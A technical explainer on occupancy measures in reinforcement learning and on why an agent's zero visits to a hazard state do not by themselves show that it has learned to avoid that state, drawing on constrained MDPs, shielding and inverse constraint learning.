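# State-visitation distributions as evidence of what an agent has learned to avoid

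## What a visitation distribution records

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make decisions by acting in an environment and collecting a numerical reward. The agent's state-visitation distribution is the share of its time that it spends in each state, or situation, when it follows a fixed way of acting in a given environment. Engineers can estimate this distribution from logs and use it as evidence when safety is at stake. If the logs show no time spent in a hazard, a state the designers want the agent to keep out of, the agent may have learned to avoid it. But the agent may also have been unable to reach the hazard, had no reason to go there, or been stopped by something outside itself.

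### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where the agent starts, transition probabilities, and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every pair of state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action.

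In one example, an agent starts at a fork, F, and has to reach a goal, G. The short route from F to G passes through a hazard, H, and the long route passes through three harmless states, B1, B2 and B3. A door in front of H is either open or closed for the whole run, and the agent can see which. If the agent steps towards a closed door, it stays at F. Once the agent reaches G, it stays there permanently and receives a reward of 1 at every step. All other states give no reward.

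A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of the agent taking each action a in each state s. In this example, "Go by B1 when the door is closed" is part of a policy, and a complete policy also covers the open door.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that a γ closer to 1 makes the agent more far-sighted. The sum of a run's discounted rewards is its return, and the goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

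### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure is the visitation distribution over pairs of states and actions, with the same discounting. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, a paper on agents that exploit flawed reward functions, define it for a policy π as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a), with t running over 0, 1, 2, …

The visitation measure μ(s, a) is 1 − γ times the discounted sum, over all steps t, of the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the measure sum to 1, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). Summing μ(s, a) over the actions gives μ(s), the discounted occupancy of the state alone, which *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2026) traces to work by Manne in 1960.

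*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ as a geometric distribution over time steps. If γ = 0.9, for example, the weights match a clock that has a 1 in 10 chance of stopping at each step. A state's occupancy is the probability that the agent is there when the clock stops.

In the example, when the door is closed and the agent takes the long route, it is at F only at step 0, so F has a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. It is at B1 only at step 1, so B1 has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The same calculation applies to each later state until step 4, and all the remaining weight is on G because the agent is there from then on.

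| State | Door closed, long route | Door open, short route |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| H | 0 | 0.09 |
| B1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.081 | 0 |
| B3 | 0.0729 | 0 |
| G | 0.6561 | 0.81 |

The agent spends exactly one step in B1 and one in B3, but B3 has the smaller occupancy because the agent reaches it later. A small occupancy can therefore mean that a visit is rare or that it comes late. For example, a hazard that the agent crosses on every run, but only at step 50, would have an occupancy of about 0.0005. Zero occupancy is less ambiguous. Occupancy is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is zero only if every term is zero. The agent therefore has no chance of entering a state with zero occupancy (an unvisited state) at any step, under that policy and in that environment. This holds for the true occupancy, but an estimate from a finite log can be zero by chance.

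Other definitions are in use, and the choice matters for hazards. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses an undiscounted measure, the average time that the process spends on each pair. In a run that never ends, this average would put all the weight on G and none on H, even if the agent walked through H, because one step is a vanishing fraction of an endless run. Huang and Jiang, in *Occupancy-based Policy Gradient*, treat runs of fixed length and keep a separate distribution for each step. On the short route, their distribution for step 1 would give H probability 1. Like the undiscounted average, the discounted measure combines the steps into one distribution, but it still gives some weight to a single early visit.

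### What the occupancy measure determines

Once the occupancies are known, the expected return follows by simple weighting. With the return also multiplied by 1 − γ, to put it on the scale of a single step's reward,

J = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Milosevic and Scherf prove this by changing the order of summation. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the probability of the pair at that step times its reward. They discount this, sum over the steps, and swap the two sums, which is valid because rewards are bounded and the discounted series converges. The factor multiplying each r(s, a) is then μ(s, a), by definition.

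In the example, only G gives a reward, so the return is 0.6561 for the long route and 0.81 for the short route. An open door raises the return by 0.1539 for an agent that uses it.

Not every set of numbers that sums to 1 is an occupancy measure. The agent has to get to a state from somewhere, and the flow equations (often called Bellman flow equations) express this. For every state s,

μ(s) = (1 − γ) ν(s) + γ Σ μ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

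where ν(s) is the probability of starting in s, P is the transition probability, and the sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′) from which the agent might arrive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reads them as a conservation law, with the discounted rate of entering a state equal to the rate of leaving it. For G on the long route the inflow comes from B3 and from G itself: 0.9 × (0.0729 + 0.6561) = 0.6561, as it should be. For H with the door closed, every transition probability into it is zero and the agent does not start there, so the equation forces μ(H) = 0 whatever the policy.

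Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy the flow equations are the occupancies of some policy, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes. That policy is π(a|s) = μ(s, a)/μ(s). The ratio is undefined at unvisited states, where μ(s) = 0. For those states, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign equal probability to every action and call the choice arbitrary.

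### Constraints on occupancy

An agent trained on reward alone can learn to enter places where its designers do not want it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that unconstrained reinforcement learning earned high returns in Safety Gym, a set of simulated test tasks, while violating the safety limits. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward at the hazard, but the penalty has to be the right size. With a penalty of p for each step in H, the short route in the example returns 0.81 − 0.09p. At p = 1 that is 0.72, which is still more than the long route's 0.6561, so an agent that maximizes return still goes through H. The long route has the higher return only when p is above 1.71.

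A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two things apart. Alongside the reward it has a cost function c(s, a) and a budget b, and it asks for the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy

Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b.

Cost, like return, is a weighted sum of occupancies, so constraining it adds only one linear inequality to the flow equations. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process that must not overheat. A step that ends above the maximum temperature incurs a high cost, other steps incur little or none, and the expected total must stay under a threshold.

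Let the cost be 1 in H and 0 elsewhere, so the constraint is μ(H) ≤ b. If the door is open and b = 0.045, the best the agent can do is toss a fair coin at F and take the short route on heads, which gives an H occupancy of 0.045 and a return of about 0.733. The agent then meets its constraint exactly but walks through the hazard on half of its runs. *Physical AI* notes that, in general, an expected budget does not guarantee safety on individual runs. A budget of zero is the exception because costs are never negative, so the average can be zero only if the agent has no chance of incurring any cost.

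Penalties and budgets are still closely related. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, if the objective also includes a suitable term, such as a bonus for randomness, and the constraint can be met with room to spare, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with a fixed penalty per unit of cost. Without such a term, the unconstrained problem can also have solutions that break the budget. In the example, the penalty is 1.71, at which both routes return 0.6561. The coin toss is then optimal, but so is taking the short route every time, which breaks the budget.

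A visitation distribution depends on the environment as well as the policy. If a closed door makes H unreachable, every policy satisfies even a budget of zero, including one that would go through H as soon as it could.

### What it would mean to have learned the constraint

Saying that an agent has learned to avoid a hazard H usually means more than that it meets a budget. It means that the agent has an internalized constraint, a disposition of its own to stay out of H when H is reachable and entering it would be advantageous. An agent can stay out of H without this disposition if H is unreachable, if the route through H is no better than the route around it, or if a guard turns the agent back.

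"Would pay" must refer to the task reward alone, excluding any penalty at the hazard. Otherwise, a penalty large enough to teach avoidance would also make H unrewarding, and an agent that had learned from it could never meet the definition. The definition covers only how the agent acts under certain conditions, so an agent can meet it without having a concept of danger.

Those conditions may never have occurred. Sugar is soluble even if it has never been wet, and an agent may likewise have or lack an internalized constraint without ever having had an exposure, meaning an occasion on which it could have entered the hazard. Because the agent in the example sees the door, F with the door open and F with the door closed are strictly two different states. The claim is about what the policy does in F when the door is open, but a log from closed-door runs contains only F with the door closed.

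Agents that seldom visited unsafe states in training can behave differently from one another once deployed. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a two-dimensional navigation task with a trap region. Agents trained by the baseline methods tended not to visit unsafe states during training, learned nothing about them, and frequently crashed when deployed. The paper's own method trained a reward model on hypothetical behaviour, without visiting any states. That model classified all the unsafe states correctly, and the agent that used it avoided crashing. The experiment was small, with three random seeds, but it shows that an agent can stay away from unsafe states during training without having learned to avoid them.

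### Three agents, one log

Suppose an engineer receives logs from three agents, all recorded with the door closed. Each agent took the long route every time, so all three logs show the same occupancies: F 0.1, B1 0.09, B2 0.081, B3 0.0729, G 0.6561 and H 0.

The first agent trained for a while with the door open and was penalized whenever it entered H. The second never saw the door open, so it could not enter H or learn anything about it. The third trained with a shield, an external filter that blocks or replaces actions judged unsafe, and the shield blocked the step into H. What an agent learns when it trains with a shield is an open question. In the snake-game experiments in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained without a shield were better at avoiding violations than agents trained with one when all of them ran unshielded.

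The engineer has the logs but not the histories. Somebody is about to open the door and wants to know which agents, if any, will still go via B1. Can the engineer tell from where the agents have been, and if not, what else would need to be recorded?

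## Why zero visits fit several explanations

Zero occupancy on a hazard has four possible explanations, and more than one can hold at once:

- The hazard was absent, or no sequence of actions led to it.
- The agent could have entered, but entering would not have raised its return.
- Something outside the agent, such as a shield or a human operator, stopped it.
- The agent keeps out even when the way is open and entering would pay.

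Only the last is an internalized constraint. The flow equation for H shows where each explanation enters. With μ(s, a) written as μ(s)π(a|s), it reads

μ(H) = (1 − γ) ν(H) + γ Σ μ(s) π(a|s) P(H | s, a), summed over all states and actions.

μ(H) is zero only if every term is zero. This means that the agent never starts in H and that, for each state s and action a, either the agent never reaches s, it never takes a there (π is zero), or a does not lead to H (P is zero). P is zero if the hazard is absent or sealed off. π is zero both when the hazard is unprofitable and when the agent avoids it, and nothing else in the equation distinguishes these two cases.

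A shield can show up in either place, depending on which actions the log records. If the log records the actions the agent proposed, a blocked action looks like one that failed to lead to H, so P is zero. If it records the actions carried out after the shield intervened, the forbidden action never appears, and the agent seems to have chosen well even though the shield blocked its choice.

The three agents in the running example are the penalized agent, the closed-door agent (which never saw the door open) and the shielded agent. The closed door alone is enough to explain the closed-door agent's zero visits.

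### Many policies, one record

Dividing μ(s, a) by μ(s) gives the policy wherever μ(s) is above zero. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that two policies with the same occupancy measure visit the same states and choose each action there with the same probability. If one policy visits a state, at least one state-action pair there has positive weight, so the other policy must visit the state too. Both policies also give the state the same total weight, so the ratios μ(s, a)/μ(s) are equal.

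The converse also holds. Changing a policy only at unvisited states does not change its occupancy measure, because the agent never reaches those states. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) relies on this fact. An occupancy measure therefore determines the policy at visited states and places no constraint on it elsewhere. The same is true of the undiscounted measure, from which *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) recovers the policy by the same division, marking it "arbitrary otherwise".

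No agent in the three logs visits F with the door open. Let q be the probability that an agent in that state steps into H. Every q from 0 to 1 fits the logs equally well, and no number of additional closed-door runs would narrow the range.

Even at visited states, an occupancy measure doesn't show whether the agent's choices depend on what happened earlier in the run. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) notes that any policy with such choices has the same occupancy measure as some policy that uses only the current state. Suppose an agent tries the closed door once on every run, stays at F, and then takes the long route. Its occupancy is 0.1 for trying the door and 0.09 for leaving by B1. An agent without memory that tries the door with probability 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, every time it is at F has the same occupancies. If somebody opened the door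 and both agents went on choosing as before, the first would walk through H on every run and the second on about 53% of runs.

A log that records states but not actions provides even less information. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) points out that all policies produce the same state visits where actions don't affect the next state. If agents could also wait at F, a log of states would look the same whether an agent waited or kept pushing at the closed door. But the three agents each spent only one step at F, so none of them tried the door in the logged runs.

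### Constraints that never bind

The designers may have put a constraint on H during training, but a constraint affects the solution only if it binds, meaning that the agent would exceed the budget without it.

Many algorithms for constrained problems attach a price ξ, called a multiplier, to each unit of cost, and look for the policy that maximizes

Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) − ξ (Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) − b).

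Some constrained reinforcement learning methods adjust the penalty coefficient during training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a scheme in which the coefficient falls while the agent more than satisfies the requirement and rises while it falls short. Suppose visits to H have a budget of 0.045 and the door is closed, so the agent uses none of it. If the coefficient starts at 1.71 and each update subtracts the unused budget, it reaches zero after 38 updates and stays there. In general, the coefficient times the unused budget is zero at the optimum.

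A constraint also leaves the optimum unchanged when the optimal policy stays strictly under budget. Suppose a policy that breaks the budget had a higher return. Because the flow equations are linear, any mixture of the two policies' occupancies also satisfies them. A mixture with a small enough share of the over-budget policy would stay within the budget and have a higher return than the supposed optimum, which is a contradiction.

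A limit of zero visits to H leaves no slack, but it still has no effect when a closed door keeps the agent out. Every policy then makes zero visits, so the penalty per visit is multiplied by zero, and any penalty is consistent with the solution. The designers could have trained the closed-door agent under this limit, the strictest possible, without changing which policies were optimal.

### A rule or a price

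Even if the constraint binds, the visits may not reveal it. Under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two conditions (the constraint can be met with room to spare, and the regularizer is strictly convex, such as a bonus for randomness), a constraint and a suitable fixed penalty have the same solution. An agent trained under the constraint then has the same occupancy in every state as one trained with the penalty, so even a perfect record of visits could not be used to tell them apart.

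Their conditions exclude the case of most interest here, a reachable hazard with a budget of zero, because occupancy can't be below zero. The bonus for randomness (entropy regularization) also rules out zero visits by choice, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. For example, if the door is open, each step in H has a penalty of 5, the bonus has a weight of 1, and the agent has a choice only at F, the optimal policy steps into H on about 5% of runs. If an agent is known to follow such a policy, a true occupancy of zero would point to the environment or a shield, because the agent's preferences could not produce it.

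*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies strict avoidance in deterministic systems that must never enter a set of failure states. It proves that some finite penalty always makes the optimal controllers both safe and optimal for the original constrained task, and that larger penalties preserve this result. In the running example with the door open, a return-maximizing agent likewise leaves the same record at any penalty above 1.71, whether 2 or 2,000.

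A budget between the extremes can leave evidence in an agent's behavior, because a constrained problem may require random choice, while every unconstrained problem without regularization has an optimal policy that doesn't. A fixed penalized reward therefore doesn't always reproduce the constrained solution, and *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that it does the "scalarization fallacy". In one small example in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, the constrained optimum takes an action with probability 2/3. A persistent mixture of actions would be weak evidence of a budget, though a bonus for randomness could also produce it. However, *ReLOAD* makes an exception for extreme thresholds, and zero is the lowest possible threshold for visits.

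A strict rule against entering H and a penalty for entering it can lead to different behavior when the reward at G changes. If that reward rises tenfold, the penalty needed to keep a return-maximizing agent out of H rises from 1.71 to 17.1. Such an agent with a penalty of 5 would have avoided H before the increase but would now go through it, while an agent under a strict rule would still avoid it. The engineer does not know the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the agent would have learned that H was worth crossing even at the original reward, and its closed-door log would look the same.

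*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) contrasts learned avoidance with a built-in prohibition. In its model, after an agent has met a situation n times without humans ever rewarding the forbidden task, its chance of violating the constraint is α/(α + β + n), where α and β describe its starting disposition. If both are 1, the chance is 1 in 10 after 8 exposures and 1 in 100 after 98, but it never reaches zero. Later experience can also reverse the disposition. A built-in prohibition makes the action unavailable from the start, so the agent never violates it, but the agent also can never learn that the prohibition was a mistake. A short log could easily show no violations from either agent.

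### Rewards that explain the same visits

An engineer might instead try to work out what the agent wants and predict from that what it will do when the door opens. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. There are usually many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour characterize all of them for the constrained case. Starting from one reward that explains the record, the engineer can make any of these changes and still explain it:

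- Add a function of the current state and subtract its discounted expected value at the next state. This is called potential shaping. Over a whole run the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state.
- Raise the reward in proportion to the cost, for any constraint that the agent meets with equality.
- Lower the reward of any pair of state and action that has zero occupancy.

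Constraints with unused budget do not appear in the list, so the visits carry no information about them. Because of the last change, no record of avoidance can put a lower limit on the reward at H. If the door is open and a return-maximizing agent still takes the long route, the engineer learns that the reward at H is at most −1.71, but it could be −2 or −2,000. If the door is closed, the visits don't set an upper limit either.

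One of their examples shows how a binding constraint can prevent an observer from working out the reward. An agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2 and gets a bonus for randomness. It may take the better action at most three quarters of the time, and it does so exactly that often. An observer who didn't know about the limit would infer a reward gap of about 1.1 instead of 2. Knowing the limit, the observer could conclude only that the gap is at least 1.1.

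Their main theorem on generalizability assumes the two conditions above and a regularizer that keeps every action in use. All the recovered rewards then give the same optimal behaviour under nearby transition probabilities and any constraint budget if and only if they match the true reward up to a constant. They cannot all match it this closely if there is more than one state and the reward can be any function of state and action, because potential shaping always leaves more freedom than adding a constant. Such a match is possible if the engineer has good grounds for considering only a narrow class of rewards.

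Suppose two reward functions differ only at H, where one gives 0 and the other gives −2. With the door closed, both explain the log perfectly. With the door open, the short route through H returns 0.81 under the first and 0.63 under the second, while the long route returns 0.6561 under both. The first therefore predicts that the agent will take the short route, and the second predicts the long one.

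Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theorem in a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas, giving the algorithms the expert's exact occupancy measure to rule out sampling error. When the algorithm knew about the restrictions and considered rewards only on the 20 boundary cells, the recovered reward worked almost perfectly, even after the restrictions were lifted. When it ignored the restrictions and could assign a reward to any cell, the recovered policy fell short of the best objective value by only 0.010 with the restrictions in place but by 0.59 without them, so its close fit to the recorded visits did not predict how it would perform once the restrictions were lifted.

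*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves, for a wide class of models of behaviour, that a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities may have the wrong optimal policies under another. Watching the same expert in two environments can remove the ambiguity, but only if the environments differ enough. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct a case in which the recovered reward is the negative of the true one, yet the expert is still nearly optimal under it in both environments. The expert's actions barely affect which state comes next, so its behaviour hardly depends on which state it prefers.

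If a state is unreachable, no number of trajectories from the same environment can reveal its reward, as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method chooses which environment to watch the expert in next, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. In the running example, the environment to choose is the one with the door open.

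### Where behaviour at unvisited states comes from

The agent will still do something at F when the door opens, and the way it trained affects what. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that raises its expected return. When the policy stores a separate probability for each action in each state, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient as

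∂V/∂π(a|s) = μ(s) Q(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where V is the expected discounted return and Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect after taking a in s. The state's occupancy multiplies everything. For the closed-door agent, μ is zero at F with the door open, so the gradient there is zero, even if stepping into H would cost a million. If the agent began training with equal probabilities for its two actions at F, it still has a 50% chance of entering H.

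Training can look finished in the meantime. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy only if the policy adequately covers the states an optimal policy would visit. The closed-door agent can have a gradient of zero everywhere without having learned anything about an open door.

Most large systems do not store each state separately. Updating a table changes a single entry, but in function approximators such as neural networks, states share parameters, so learning about one state can change predictions for another (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The agent's behavior at an unvisited state then depends on how the network represents that state.

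Suppose the closed-door agent computes a score for the long route at F, where a score of 0 means it takes that route 50% of the time and a score of 4 means 98%. In one design, the score is a general weight plus an extra weight that counts only when the door is open. Closed-door training raises the general weight to 4 and leaves the extra weight at 0, so the agent also takes the long route 98% of the time when the door is open. In another design, each door position has its own weight, so the agent still takes the long route 50% of the time when the door is open. The training and the closed-door logs are the same in both designs. The agent at 98% would mostly stay out of H, but only from habit, since it has no information about H. Training with the door open and no penalty would gradually remove the habit, because the short route has the higher return.

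*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for linear controllers trained to drive a system's state to zero. The controller starts with no response to any state, and however long it trains, it never develops a response to states at right angles to every state it met during training.

### Visits during training and visits afterwards

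The relevant states in that result are all those met during training, including ones the finished controller never visits. In another case, the untrained controller lets the system drift through every dimension of the state space. With a suitable learning rate, a single update produces the final controller, which sends the starting state straight to zero. A log of the final controller would show only the starting state and zero. Yet the controller also performs well from starting states along the other dimensions. With 5 dimensions and runs of 45 steps, its error from those states is under 3% of the error of a controller that learned only about the original starting state.

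An agent may have met a hazard early in training and then stopped going there. The final policy's occupancy of that state would be zero, but a count over all of training would include the early visits. *Curious Explorer* (2021) estimates a policy's visits from fresh runs, and notes that counting during learning would take fewer samples but be less precise, because the policy keeps changing.

Suppose the penalized agent did 10,000 training runs, entered H on each of the first 500, and never entered again. It entered H on 5% of runs overall, about the same as an agent that enters H on one run in twenty throughout training, so the engineer needs to know when the visits happened. If someone closed the door or switched on a shield after run 500, the timing alone doesn't show whether the agent learned to avoid H.

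| Agent | Visits to H in the closed-door log | Visits to F with the door open in training | Visits to H in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized | None | Yes | Yes |
| Closed-door | None | None | None |
| Shielded | None | Yes | None |

The training record distinguishes the three agents, which the closed-door logs could not do. But it does not establish how they will behave, since an agent that visited H early may not keep avoiding it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes agents that underestimate future costs and keep violating their constraints. It proposes storing unsafe states in memory and adding a cost whenever the agent reaches a similar state.

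A training record without visits also doesn't prove that an agent learned nothing about the hazard. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) confines training to a set of safe states, so hazard visits are zero by design, and regularization keeps the final policy close to the safe one that collected the data. The shielded agent also has zero visits, but during training it stood in front of the open door and may have tried to go through. Whether any attempts taught it something depends on what the training algorithm did with the blocked steps.

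## Judging missing visits against an unconstrained agent

If an agent does not visit a hazard, that is evidence of a constraint only to the extent that an agent without the constraint would have visited it. The engineer therefore needs to compare the log with an unconstrained baseline, a model of how an agent with the same task but no constraint would behave. Most work on this comparison is in inverse constraint learning, which tries to recover an agent's constraints from its recorded behaviour and a known reward.

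### What a clean run is worth

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an agent that is good at its task but not perfect. The probability of a trajectory ξ, the full sequence of states and actions in one run, is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where R(ξ) is the trajectory's return and Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory. Trajectories with high rewards are the most common, but all of them have some chance.

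A hard constraint, one that allows no visits to the hazard at all, removes every trajectory that enters it. If the baseline enters on a share p of its runs, the sum shrinks from Z to (1 − p)Z, and each remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable as before. For N independent runs that all stay clear of the hazard, these factors multiply, so the log favours the constraint over its absence by a likelihood ratio of

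(1/(1 − p))ᴺ.

A single visit to the hazard brings the ratio down to zero.

| Share of baseline runs that enter the hazard (p) | Clean runs in the log (N) | Ratio in favour of a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | about 35 |
| 0.001 | 10 | about 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 2.7 |
| 0 | any number | exactly 1 |

The ratio multiplies the engineer's starting odds. If the odds of a constraint were 1 to 10, a ratio of 35 raises them to 3.5 to 1. At p = 0.001, reaching that ratio would take nearly 3,600 clean runs. In the last row the door is closed, so no baseline could enter H and the log does not change the odds.

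With the door open, the agent collects a discounted reward of 8.1 on the short route and 6.561 on the long route (the earlier 0.81 and 0.6561, without the factor 1 − γ). If the agent's only choice is at F, the formula predicts that the baseline agent walks through H on 82% of runs. Ten runs that all avoid H are then about 34 million times more likely under a constraint against H than under the baseline.

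That figure compares a hard constraint with no constraint, but an agent could also avoid H because of a finite penalty. The earlier agent with a penalty of 5 at H enters it on about 5% of runs. Ten runs without a visit to H favour a hard constraint over that penalty by only 1.7 to 1, so they barely distinguish the two.

The constraint may also come from outside the agent. Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" for anything that the general model permits but the particular system doesn't do. Their example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. A shield that blocks the agent from H would produce the same ratio as a learned aversion to H. The engineer can conclude from a large ratio that the baseline has left something out, but needs other evidence to identify what.

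The formula holds exactly only in deterministic environments, where each action has one possible result. If results are random, an agent can try to stay out of H and still enter it by accident. Scobee and Sastry expect the formula to be roughly right if chance has little effect on what the agent does. Their appendix suggests a correction for random environments, but it assumes that the dataset excludes runs that entered a forbidden state by accident. That assumption may be reasonable for hand-picked demonstrations, but hardly for a safety log, which should include those runs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists several later methods for random environments.

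The method also needs the reward to be known, and it treats all candidate constraints as equally likely at the start.

### Finding the constraint

The engineer may not know what the agent was avoiding. Scobee and Sastry use two algorithms to search for it among individual states, actions and features (properties a state-action pair can have, such as being on green ground).

The first algorithm computes p for every candidate. It follows the baseline's probability forward through time and keeps a running total for each candidate, adding at each step only the probability of runs that reach the candidate for the first time. The totals at the end of the time horizon are the values of p. An occupancy measure would not work because it counts repeat visits. An agent that spends ten steps in a hazard on one run in ten spends as much time there on average as an agent that crosses it in one step on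 every run, but p is 0.1 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

The second algorithm builds up a set of constraints:

1. Start with no constraints.
2. Discard every candidate that some demonstration violates, and pick the one with the highest p among the rest.
3. Work out how much closer the model's predictions would come to the demonstrations if this candidate were forbidden. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match.
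4. If the improvement is no greater than a set threshold, stop. Otherwise add the constraint, recompute p for the remaining candidates, and go back to step 2.

Picking the best candidate at each step doesn't always give the best set, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen set rules out at least 63% as much of the baseline's probability as the best set of the same size.

Forbidding a candidate reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p), where p is the share of runs under the current model that the constraint would rule out. The chosen threshold of 0.1 therefore admits a constraint only if p is more than about 9.5%. This does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so a hazard that the baseline would cross on 5% of runs never qualifies, even if a million demonstrations all avoid it.

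One test of this method used a 9-by-9 grid, where the agent can move in eight directions and has to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by a short path. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed one constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so an agent would hardly ever make it even without the ban, and its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising.

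False positives rose with lower thresholds and fell with more demonstrations. At a threshold of 0.1, a constraint that only just qualifies has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 after 10 runs and about 22,000 after 100. The grid has around ninety candidates, so some harmless ones will go unvisited by chance in ten runs. A cell that the agent crosses on 10% of its runs has a 35% chance of being absent from ten runs, but less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of being absent from a hundred.

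The second test used 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells one foot square and inferred the baseline's reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it also wrongly marked three cells as forbidden. It missed some of the obstacle's cells because the constraints it had already chosen made visits to them unlikely. A lower threshold could have picked up those cells, at the risk of adding more false ones.

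### Which state to blame

If the agent always takes the best permitted route, p is either 1 or 0 (leaving ties aside), and one clean run can prove that something on the better route is off limits. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) starts from this case. Its method samples trajectories that cost less than the demonstrated one and respect all the known limits. Each of these must break an unknown constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. An integer program then labels every cell of the map as safe or unsafe, so that demonstrated paths contain no unsafe cells and each lower-cost path contains at least one.

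In the running example, H is the only state between F and G on the short route, so H must be the forbidden state. If the route had several states between them, the engineer would know only that at least one was forbidden.

Chou and colleagues show how much this matters on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. The grid has 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, over 33 million. Four demonstrations, used only to identify safe cells, narrow these to 256. Adding the paths that would have scored better on the task but that the demonstrator did not take narrows them to 3. No further demonstration can distinguish these three, because no task has a better-scoring path that crosses just one of the two cells still in doubt.

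They also prove that, in general, if an agent moves at most a distance Δx per step, demonstrations can establish that a state is unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the unsafe region's edge. Any path that is better by the agent's objective and reaches a deeper unsafe state also passes through this outer layer, so the layer alone could explain why the agent avoided the path. In the test with volunteers, the evidence was also insufficient for the obstacle's interior.

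Real demonstrators are seldom perfect. If a demonstration may be up to 10% worse than the best route, the fact that the demonstrator didn't take a path that is 5% better doesn't show that the path is unsafe. The method can either discard such paths, at the expense of learning less from the demonstrations, or assign each one a probability of being unsafe.

### Why a free search forbids everything unseen

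Scobee and Sastry search for the constraint that removes as much of the baseline's probability as possible without ruling out any demonstration. If a constraint can forbid any set of state-action pairs, the best one always forbids every pair missing from the demonstrations. This constraint fits the data better than the true one but is useless for a new task.

They guard against this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping early. They also suggest penalizing the size of the constraint or choosing from a library of plausible constraints. A narrow class of candidates helps too, because a constraint that has to be a straight line across the map, for example, cannot wind around every visited state.

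Another remedy uses positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier on data where some examples are labeled positive and the rest are unlabeled. The demonstrated states are known to be safe, so they are the positive examples. The unlabeled states, only some of which are safe, come from a policy that seeks high reward. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, assume that every safe state has the same chance, f, of being labeled. The chance that a state is safe is then the chance that it is labeled, divided by f. So they train a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled states and lower its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.5f. If f is 0.4, for example, a state counts as unsafe only if the classifier puts its chance of being labeled at 20% or less.

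The assumption is strong because it requires the demonstrator and the reward-seeking policy to visit safe states in similar proportions. If there were a harmless state just beyond H on the short route, the policy would pass through it and the demonstrator never would, so the classifier would mark it as unsafe.

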